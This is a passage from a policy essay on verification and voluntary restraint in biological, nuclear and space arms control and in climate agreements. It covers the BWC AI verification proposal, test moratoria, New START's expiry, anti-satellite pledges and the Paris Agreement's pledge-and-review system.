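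### An AI system to verify the convention

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025).

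An American president was now promising verification in the field where the United States had rejected it in 2001. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Many specialists doubted that AI could do the verification. Fluegel agreed with much of their criticism but thought they were overlooking a political opportunity, and urged them to focus less on the details of the proposal and more on using American interest to strengthen the convention.

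AI software that searched scientific papers, trade records and satellite images might detect suspicious activity without anyone entering a laboratory. This would help states learn more on their own, which Coe and Vaynman identify as one way around the trade-off. But published sources will not show what a laboratory is growing. The software would need the laboratory's internal records for that, and the owner would have the same reasons to withhold them as in 2001.

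Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. An AI system could in principle do this, but every government would have to believe that no rival had tampered with the software or could read the data it collected. Russia, for example, would be hard to convince if the system were American.

The administration became less specific over the following months. In October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted other countries to help it develop a "suite" of modern tools to support the convention. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the keynote at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion.

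The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* is sceptical of this follow-up. Its author had expected a serious initiative to produce concept notes, a working paper or an official statement explaining the idea before the December meetings. The setting was also unfavourable, as Russia had blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of the convention's parties, which lasted only one day. The working group had finished its session the previous Friday without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

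The White House also had few people working on biosecurity. Biden had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of his term, but Trump cut the team sharply and at times had nobody working only on biosecurity, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026). By August 2026 the administration was paying more attention to the danger that AI could help someone create a pathogen, but it relied on a handful of staff, some part-time or borrowed from other agencies.

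Governments have not agreed on how to address that danger, or on the separate problem Trump had promised to solve, which was how to tell whether states were breaking the convention. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on using AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". When Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture. If verification had to cover all of these, inspectors would have to visit more places and could expose more secrets.

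The working group met again in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that countries made progress on a body to review scientific developments but still disagreed over how freely they should share biological materials and technology. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. As of late November 2026, the Trump administration does not appear to have published a design for its AI verification system or said whose data it would use.

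## What has voluntary restraint achieved in nuclear and space arms control?

Governments that refuse inspections sometimes still limit their weapons programs voluntarily. Since 1990 the major nuclear powers have stopped their declared test explosions and withdrawn thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and the United States has promised not to blow up satellites in tests. They did this without a treaty in force. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired, and the two governments had to decide whether to keep to its limits voluntarily. These four cases differ in how much each state gave up and how easily others could check whether it kept its word.

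### Nuclear test moratoria

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to Soviet nuclear tests in October 1991. The US Congress imposed a nine-month halt the following year, which President Clinton extended. Britain had been testing in Nevada, so it had to stop too. China stopped in July 1996.

France showed how easily a government can end a moratorium. It suspended nuclear tests in 1992, but President Jacques Chirac resumed them in 1995 and carried out six under Pacific atolls before stopping for good. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its 1974 case against France. The Court refused because the French promise in that case concerned atmospheric tests, and the new tests were underground.

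The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, would have made the restraint permanent. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Clinton and his successors kept the moratorium going anyway.

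The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, a Reuters report from March 2026, states that the United States, China and Russia must still uphold the treaty because they signed it. International law requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But how long that duty lasts is debatable when ratification has stalled for decades, and a government can end it by making clear it will not join.

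Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have declared tests, fewer than a dozen in total. Russia's last declared test was in 1990, Britain's in 1991, the United States' in 1992, and France's and China's in 1996.

The United States gave up fairly little by stopping nuclear tests. It had already conducted over a thousand, more than any other country, while China had conducted only 45, so a general halt preserved an American lead in test data. Since 1994, American laboratories have also used supercomputers and experiments to check that the country's weapons still work.

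### How the monitoring network works

In November 1996 the treaty's signatories set up a commission in Vienna to build a monitoring system that would be ready when the treaty took effect. The treaty has never taken effect, but the commission has completed about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. Host countries operate the stations and send the data voluntarily.

| Method | Stations planned | What it detects |
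|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |

If a country sets off a bomb in a tunnel, the vibrations reach seismic stations within minutes, and analysts can locate the source from the differences in arrival times. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves. Seismic data alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive gases such as xenon, which can seep out through cracks in the rock, and use weather records to trace them to their source.

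The Vienna data centre sends the measurements and its own analysis to all the signatories, including those that have not ratified. It leaves governments to judge whether the evidence shows a test. When North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, the unfinished network picked up the vibrations even though the explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tons of TNT. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of xenon.

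The designers wanted the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. In many places it can detect smaller ones, but a country can muffle a blast by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. In doubtful cases, the treaty would let inspectors search the site if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed. Until the treaty enters into force, the system has to rely on its sensors because it can't send inspectors.

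### Small explosions and Trump's order

American accusations of cheating mostly concern explosions near or below the limit of what the network can detect. The United States holds that the ban covers any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, which officials call the "zero-yield" standard. CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* reports that the State Department accused Russia in 2020 of experiments that broke this standard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* reports that the department was less definite about China, saying that explosive containment chambers and extensive digging at the Lop Nur test site "raise concerns". Russia denied the charge against it and suggested the Americans might be preparing their own site in Nevada.

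By 2026 the American charge against China was firmer. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that two senior State Department officials said in February that China had conducted a nuclear test. In March one of them, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the Chinese programme involved yields "in the hundreds of tons". Moscow and Beijing deny testing, and some outside experts have challenged the American claims. If the explosions took place, other governments would have trouble confirming them without American intelligence.

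In October 2025, just before meeting Xi, President Trump ordered a change of policy, announcing that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But DiNanno later told the senators that the administration had made no decision on "how or what any testing program would look like". He did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, though he said officials had not discussed resuming tests in the atmosphere.

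In August his colleague Christopher Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). By about 21 October, Washington had still not said clearly whether it would do so. Around that date, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* described an explosion at the Nevada site. The NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, had carried it out with conventional explosives on 30 September to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Engineers had dug a very large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a muffled nuclear test. Trevithick (2026) notes in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that China is alleged to be hiding this kind of test.

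The American moratorium has lasted 34 years in practice, but the government no longer promises to continue it. "Equal basis" is an odd standard for secret tests, because if the United States copied what it says China is doing, its explosions would be small enough to be hard to detect, and other countries might not know whether the moratorium had ended.

Neither the United States nor China has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), so neither can use the inspections that might settle their dispute. Additional monitoring stations would help. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* proposes placing them on or near the old test ranges in Russia, China and the United States, where they could detect explosions equivalent to a few tons of TNT. Governments could agree to host the stations voluntarily. Hosting them would reveal less than a full inspection and wouldn't require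 US Senate approval.

### Tactical nuclear weapons

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and include artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles. No treaty has limited their number. In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 of them overseas, mostly assigned to NATO, while estimates of the Soviet stockpile ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

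The Soviet Union was breaking up, and President George H. W. Bush worried that Moscow might lose control of its weapons. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited Gorbachev to follow.

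Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, point to such voluntary steps as an option when formal negotiations stall.

The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and eliminating them in 2003. It destroyed about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had promised in December 1991 to send the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, and they did so. NTI estimates that the initiatives, which were announced in speeches, took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service on both sides. The total is uncertain because most of the weapons were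 Soviet, and nobody outside Moscow knew how many the Soviet Union had to begin with. The highest and lowest estimates of the Soviet stockpile differ by 9,700 weapons, almost twice the number the United States had overseas.

The presidents did not provide for inspections or data exchanges. Because the pledges came in speeches, they also left important terms undefined, such as what counted as eliminating a weapon. Russia later gave some figures, which the Arms Control Association lists alongside the original pledges.

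| Russian weapons | Pledge in 1991–92 | Russian general's account in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Eliminate all | Russia had "committed itself" to removing them |
| Air force | Cut by half | Cut by 50% |
| Air defence | Cut by half | Cut by 60% |
| Navy | Cut by a third | Cut by 30% on nuclear submarines |

The general gave no figure for the ground forces, the part of the pledge that has caused the most trouble. In 2005 another Russian general told American officials that he could not say Russia would carry out all its promises. In 2018 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and stored the rest centrally. The United States concluded in 2020 that Russia was keeping nuclear warheads for its army's short-range missiles, contrary to the pledge.

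The American assessment has not been consistent, though. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department's 2022 review found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. Without agreed definitions or inspections, outsiders cannot tell whether this finding reflected a change in Russia's conduct or in how the department judged it.

Both countries have since moved away from the original promises. Russia assured other governments in 2005 that it kept all its tactical weapons on its own territory, but Vladimir Putin announced in 2023 that he was moving some to Belarus. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines. If the navy carried it routinely, that would end one of Bush's pledges.

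The initiatives worked quickly because neither side gave up much. Short-range missiles based in West Germany had little purpose once the Warsaw Pact was dissolving, and scattered Soviet warheads were a danger to Moscow as well. Tactical nuclear weapons became more valuable to Russia as its conventional forces weakened and NATO expanded. The two governments agreed in 1997 to explore further measures on these weapons, but no measures followed. In 2005 Russia made new talks conditional on the United States removing its nuclear bombs from Europe.

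### New START's limits after the treaty

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, covered the weapons that could reach each other's territory. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

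Inspections had stopped well before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia suspended them during the pandemic in 2020. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was closing its sites to inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions made it impossible for its own inspectors to travel. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits.

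Russia last declared its deployed warheads in September 2022, reporting 1,549, one below the treaty's ceiling. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department then reported that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the limit throughout 2022, although it thought Russia had probably been below it at the end of the year. So the United States was already less certain about Russia's compliance while the treaty was still legally in force.

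In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. Trump told reporters the idea sounded good but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Afterwards Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating, and said he wanted a modernised treaty instead, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*.

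The next day DiNanno rejected continued observance because the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and failed to curb Russia's, The Washington Times (2026) reports. He also objected that it omitted Russian tactical weapons. China says it is neither fair nor reasonable to ask it to join nuclear disarmament talks when its forces are so much smaller. Fox News reports that the United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each and that China is projected to reach about 1,000 by 2030.

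Washington's position has some merit, because a bilateral limit doesn't restrain a third country that is building up. But under a one-year extension, the United States could still have sought a wider deal, and could have ended the arrangement if China's build-up required it. The stronger objection is that Putin's offer had no inspections, so the United States would have had to take his word about warheads it could not count.

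An informal version of the offer may have survived for a time. On the day the treaty expired, Russia said the two sides were "no longer bound" by it, according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*. Six days later, the Russian parliament heard that Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did too. DiNanno had indicated that the United States would expand its own forces only if Trump ordered it. A media report said negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a gentleman's agreement, but Yeaw replied, "I know of no such agreement," according to Liang and colleagues.

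Talks had not resumed by late autumn. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, quoted a source who saw no point in Russia making further proposals. According to Vedomosti's *Рябков: Россия не видит условий для диалога с США по стратстабильности* (2026), Putin said on 1 October that he was ready to negotiate, but Moscow had received no answer to its ideas. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in their Shenzhen declaration, but Kommersant reports that the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

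Each side can still use satellites to count missile silos, bombers and submarines, and to follow the construction of new ones. A 1988 agreement also still requires the two countries to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose, and one missile can carry several. New START's inspectors used to check this by choosing a missile and counting the objects under a cover, which hid the warheads' design. The treaty also prohibited interference with the other side's satellites and other monitoring equipment, and that protection has ended too.

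Both countries have spare warheads they could add to existing missiles fairly quickly. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists told Bloomberg, in an article NDTV carried, that each may add hundreds out of fear that the other is doing so. It is too early to say whether restraint has held since February. If one side broke the old limit by adding warheads, the other might take a long time to find out.

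### Missiles against satellites

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from the ground. The following April, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of such missiles, known as direct-ascent anti-satellite weapons. The pledge still allows the United States to build and keep them, test them without hitting anything, and use them in a war. It also does not cover lasers, jamming, or satellites that attack other satellites.

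Canada joined the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests in May 2022, and France was the ninth country to follow the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). The Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) reports that 37 states had made the pledge by October 2023. Most had never had such a weapon. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have shown they can destroy a satellite this way, and of these only the United States had made the pledge.

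The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all states to commit not to conduct such tests. It passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution describes the pledge as an "urgent, initial measure" that could contribute to wider arms control in space.

Russia and China instead proposed a treaty in 2008 that would ban placing weapons in orbit and using force against objects in space, and they issued a revised draft in 2014. The United States rejected both versions. It objected that the draft left verification to a possible later protocol, and argued that existing technology could not effectively verify a ban on weapons in orbit. For example, a satellite that can approach another to repair it might also be able to damage it. The draft would also have let countries keep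 developing and stockpiling ground-based missiles like the ones China tested in 2007 and Russia tested in 2021.

Each side favoured a rule that suited it. The Russian and Chinese treaty would have restricted space-based weapons, an area where they feared American technology, but not their own missiles. The United States pledged to stop tests it no longer needed, since it had destroyed a satellite in 2008 and could keep the capability. But the American objection about verifying the treaty was reasonable as well as convenient. The American pledge is easier to verify because it concerns an event that anyone with good tracking radar can see.

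A destructive anti-satellite test leaves debris that can stay in orbit for years. By late 2022, none was left from the American test and only 11 pieces from India's, but 2,763 remained from China's and 1,225 from Russia's, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Led ASAT Test Moratorium Gains Ground*. The debris threatens every country's satellites, including the tester's own. The United States depends heavily on satellites, so it had a strong reason to discourage such tests.

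None of the four countries is publicly known to have carried out a destructive test since Russia did in 2021. The moratorium may deserve some credit, but such tests were rare before it, and Russia, China and India have held back without promising to.

Harris's pledge is clear and specific, but unlike France's, it probably isn't legally binding, because the office of vice-president does not in itself carry the power to bind a state. The American government presented the pledge as a way to establish a norm, and a later president could probably withdraw it without much legal difficulty.

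### What do the lasting cases have in common?

The most durable forms of restraint required states to give up fairly little, and outsiders could usually see a breach. The value column below is a judgement about each government's interests at the time.

| Activity | Value to the states that stopped | Can outsiders see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests of a kiloton or more | Low for the US and Russia | Usually | No declared test by the five main nuclear powers since 1996 |
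| Much smaller nuclear tests | Uncertain | Often not | Accusations and denials |
| Keeping tactical nuclear weapons | Low in 1991, later higher for Russia | Only partly | Deep cuts, then disputes |
| Adding warheads to long-range missiles | High | Not reliably | No agreed limit since February 2026 |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests | Low for the US | Yes | No publicly known test since 2021 |

Nuclear testing is the best evidence that visibility matters, because the same countries made the same promise about large and small explosions. All the serious accusations of secret tests by Russia or China since 1996 have been about small explosions, which are harder to detect.

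Visibility alone isn't enough to ensure restraint. France in 1995 and North Korea from 2006 knew that the world would notice their nuclear tests, and went ahead because they wanted the results more than they feared the reaction. It matters more that a state places little value on what it gives up, but that can change. President Nixon gave up biological weapons when his officials saw little use for them. Russia gave up tactical nuclear weapons when they were a burden and became less cooperative when it needed them.

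The successes of voluntary restraint are less impressive than they look, since governments often gave up things they hardly wanted. Still, under the 1991 initiatives, governments moved thousands of warheads to safer places within months, while a treaty might have taken years. A treaty that never entered into force has also helped the test moratoria by giving governments a common rule and a reason to build sensors to detect tests. Washington and Beijing both highly value advanced AI, so a promise to stop developing it would be much more like a limit on long-range warheads than a ban on blowing up satellites.

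## What changed when climate targets became national pledges?

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions also means giving up something valuable, because most economies still run on coal, oil and gas. Governments first tried legally binding national targets, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. At Copenhagen in 2009 they began letting each country choose its own target, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this to almost the whole world. Negotiators call the system pledge and review because each state pledges a target and others review its reports. Many more countries now have targets than under Kyoto, but together these targets would not cut emissions nearly enough to meet the goal those countries agreed on.

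### From Kyoto to Copenhagen

Kyoto gave 37 industrialised countries and the European Community individual limits for 2008 to 2012, which together came to about 5% below their 1990 emissions. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions reports. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the difference in the next period, plus a 30% penalty.

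The United States helped write the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In July 1997, months before the final talks, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that bound industrialised countries without also binding developing ones. Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Canada did join, promising to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave, saying it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on credits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Kyoto let any party leave at a year's notice, so its penalty could deter only countries that wanted to stay.

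The other 36 countries all met their limits, though nine of them needed credits from abroad. Russia and much of Eastern Europe met theirs easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. But Kyoto set no binding limits for the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined new limits for 2013 to 2020.

Many governments went to Copenhagen hoping for a stronger treaty. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled on a short political text. Several countries objected to it, so the conference only "took note" of it. The text invited countries to submit their own targets. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, and China offered to emit 40–45% less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output.

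The United States and China argued about verification even though their targets were non-binding. Washington wanted outsiders to examine China's claims, and Beijing accepted "international consultations and analysis" only if they respected national sovereignty. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) notes that the Copenhagen pledges fell far short of what was needed to limit warming to 2°C.

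| | Kyoto (1997) | Copenhagen (2009) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | Negotiators, jointly | Each country | Each country |
| Are the targets binding? | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for missing them | Yes | None | None |
| US and Chinese targets | Neither in force | Both | Both, until the US left |

### What is binding in Paris?

The *Paris Agreement* (2015) requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national climate plans, known as nationally determined contributions, and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct because a government must try to reach its target but does not break the agreement just by falling short. Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* describes the result as a mixture of aspirational goals, binding obligations of conduct and rigorous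 oversight.

The reporting rules are stricter. Parties submitting a plan "shall provide the information necessary for clarity, transparency and understanding", according to *Editorial corrections to the text*, a list of late changes from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). They must then report on their emissions and progress, normally every two years. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them. But under the agreement, this process must be non-punitive and respect national sovereignty.

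A party can therefore break international law by failing to report its emissions, but not by emitting more than it pledged. Paris is only partly voluntary. It is a treaty that combines binding procedures with national targets resembling political commitments.

### "Shall" and "should"

On 12 December 2015 the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, presented what he called "the best possible text" to the delegates in Paris. Balkinization's *The last minute correction to Paris* (2015) recounts that the final session opened and was then suspended. American officials had found a problem in Article 4.4, which said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide emissions reduction targets, while developing countries only "should" continue enhancing their efforts.

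The New Daily's *How one word nearly derailed the Paris climate deal* (2015) reports that some American legal advisers thought "shall" would create a legal obligation and send the agreement to Congress, where it had almost no chance of approval. The Senate had approved the original UN climate convention in 1992 on the understanding that presidents would seek its approval for any later agreement with binding emissions targets. Obama's lawyers believed he could accept new reporting duties without another vote.

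Secretary of State John Kerry, who had told Congress that same year that passing a treaty was impossible, telephoned Fabius. Gizmodo's *A single typo nearly killed the Paris climate accord* quotes Kerry as recalling that he said, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." Nicaragua saw a chance to reopen other parts of the text. After hurried talks, a clerk read out the change to "should" in a list of typographical errors, and few people noticed, according to E&E News' *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*. Fabius declared the agreement adopted at 7:26 that evening. The official text, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, uses "should" for both groups of countries.

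Kerry said that "shall" had been a mistake. TWN's *Paris Update No. 17* (2015), from a network that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries, cites sources who said the United States also objected because it wanted rich and poor countries to have the same legal treatment. The Senate had made a similar demand before Kyoto. Some developing countries disliked the change being presented as a technical correction.

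Changing "shall" to "should" allowed Obama to join the deal, which is unusually direct evidence that American ratification politics can shape a treaty's wording. But the Senate was not the only reason for non-binding targets, since China and India, also large emitters, did not want binding ones either.

### Leaving Paris twice

Obama accepted the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but a party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement enters into force, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The American exit therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect in January 2026.

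The United States was still outside the Paris Agreement in late 2026. Trump had also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention, and in October Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) described his administration as working to remove the country from UN climate work. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president might find it harder to rejoin than Biden did.

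The United States joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, which made it easier to enter and perhaps to leave. Senate approval would not have guaranteed that it stayed, though, since Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved. More surprisingly, he left Paris even though it would not have punished the United States for missing its target. Non-binding targets can make it easier for a government to take part, but a government that opposes the agreement's purpose may leave anyway.

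### Warming before and after the agreement

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges with the agreed temperature goals. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming this century was 3–3.5°C, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). The October 2026 edition projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges and then make similar efforts, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Meeting their net-zero targets as well would lower the projection to about 2.1°C.

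Projected warming has fallen by between 0.2 and 0.9°C since 2015, depending on which of the first two figures one uses. Part of this may reflect better modelling rather than lower emissions. In the 2025 edition, for example, projected warming under the pledges was 0.3°C lower than the year before, but a third of that drop came from changes in method.

The Paris Agreement set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, at least for some decades. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the summary of UNEP's 2026 report, which shows how far the pledges fall short.

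| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that returns to 1.5°C by 2100 with the least overshoot | 18% | 45% |

Countries' policies also fall short of their pledges. The gap looks small, with projected warming of 2.8°C under policies and 2.6°C under pledges. It appears to have narrowed since 2025, but mainly because UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its projection for pledges. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that this change and new estimates of past emissions helped worsen that projection.

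Under current policies, only six G20 members will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. Meeting a target doesn't necessarily mean cutting emissions. India's target is relative to the size of its economy, and UNEP expects its total emissions to rise. Because countries choose their own targets, those that meet them may have chosen easier targets.

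Participation is the clearest improvement on Kyoto, but it is weaker than the number of members suggests. By 30 September 2025, only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. A year later, about two thirds of countries had submitted one. Countries were late even though the Paris Agreement legally requires them to communicate a new target every five years.

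### What can Paris take credit for?

Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, but 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

The slowdown coincided with the agreement, but the agreement may not have caused it. Since 2015 the world's solar capacity has grown seven times faster than in UNEP's scenarios, as panels became much cheaper. China had been building up its solar industry for years before Paris, partly to sell panels abroad, and the EU had put a price on carbon in 2005.

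UNEP has evidence that national policies work. Its review of more than 220 evaluations found that policies for the electricity sector cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with what would have happened otherwise. Carbon taxes and trading schemes cut them by 5–13%. But these studies compare countries or firms with and without a policy, so they do not show how many governments adopted a policy because of the Paris Agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that nobody will ever observe what emissions would have been without the agreement.

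### Pledging with poker chips

In theory, review should make little difference. Barrett (2015) called it "cheap talk", since a poor review carries no direct penalty for a country. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, modelled negotiations in which each party proposes its own contribution, and found that the resulting set of pledges is inefficient. But people often respond to approval and disapproval even when no money is at stake, so Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effect of review in a laboratory.

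The experiment involved 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 39 groups of five. Each student received 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Contributing a chip of either colour paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Every chip beyond the fiftieth reduced the probability of this loss by two percentage points, so a group could avoid it by contributing all 100. The instructions did not mention climate change.

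A red chip beyond the fiftieth cost its owner €1 but was worth 45 cents to each player: 5 cents in direct return and 40 cents in reduced risk. Each player therefore did best by contributing nothing, although the group gained €2.25 from each chip and did best if everyone contributed everything.

The students first chose a group target. Then each pledged a number of chips and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see all the numbers after each stage. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another, after the pledges in one version, between the two contribution stages in another, and at the end in the third.

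Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Pledges were higher in all three versions with grading, though the statistical evidence was weak in some comparisons. Targets were clearly higher in two. Grading early or halfway through had no statistically significant effect on contributions. Groups that knew they would grade one another at the end contributed 19% more than groups without grading, which lowered the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

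| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 |

Even the groups that were certain to lose had pledged about 75 chips. Players who pledged little almost never gave much, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave very little. When players graded one another halfway through, their grades depended on what others had contributed, not on what they had pledged. One or two players who gave little at first usually ruined the result, partly because the others then gave less too.

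The experiment is weaker evidence about pledging than about review, because players made pledges in every version. It also had only nine or ten groups per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Other laboratory games have found larger benefits from pledge and review. Students who will never knowingly meet again also have less reason to protect their reputations than governments that negotiate every year. But countries face problems that the students did not, such as expressing their pledges in different units and knowing less about what others have done.

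### Would it work for AI?

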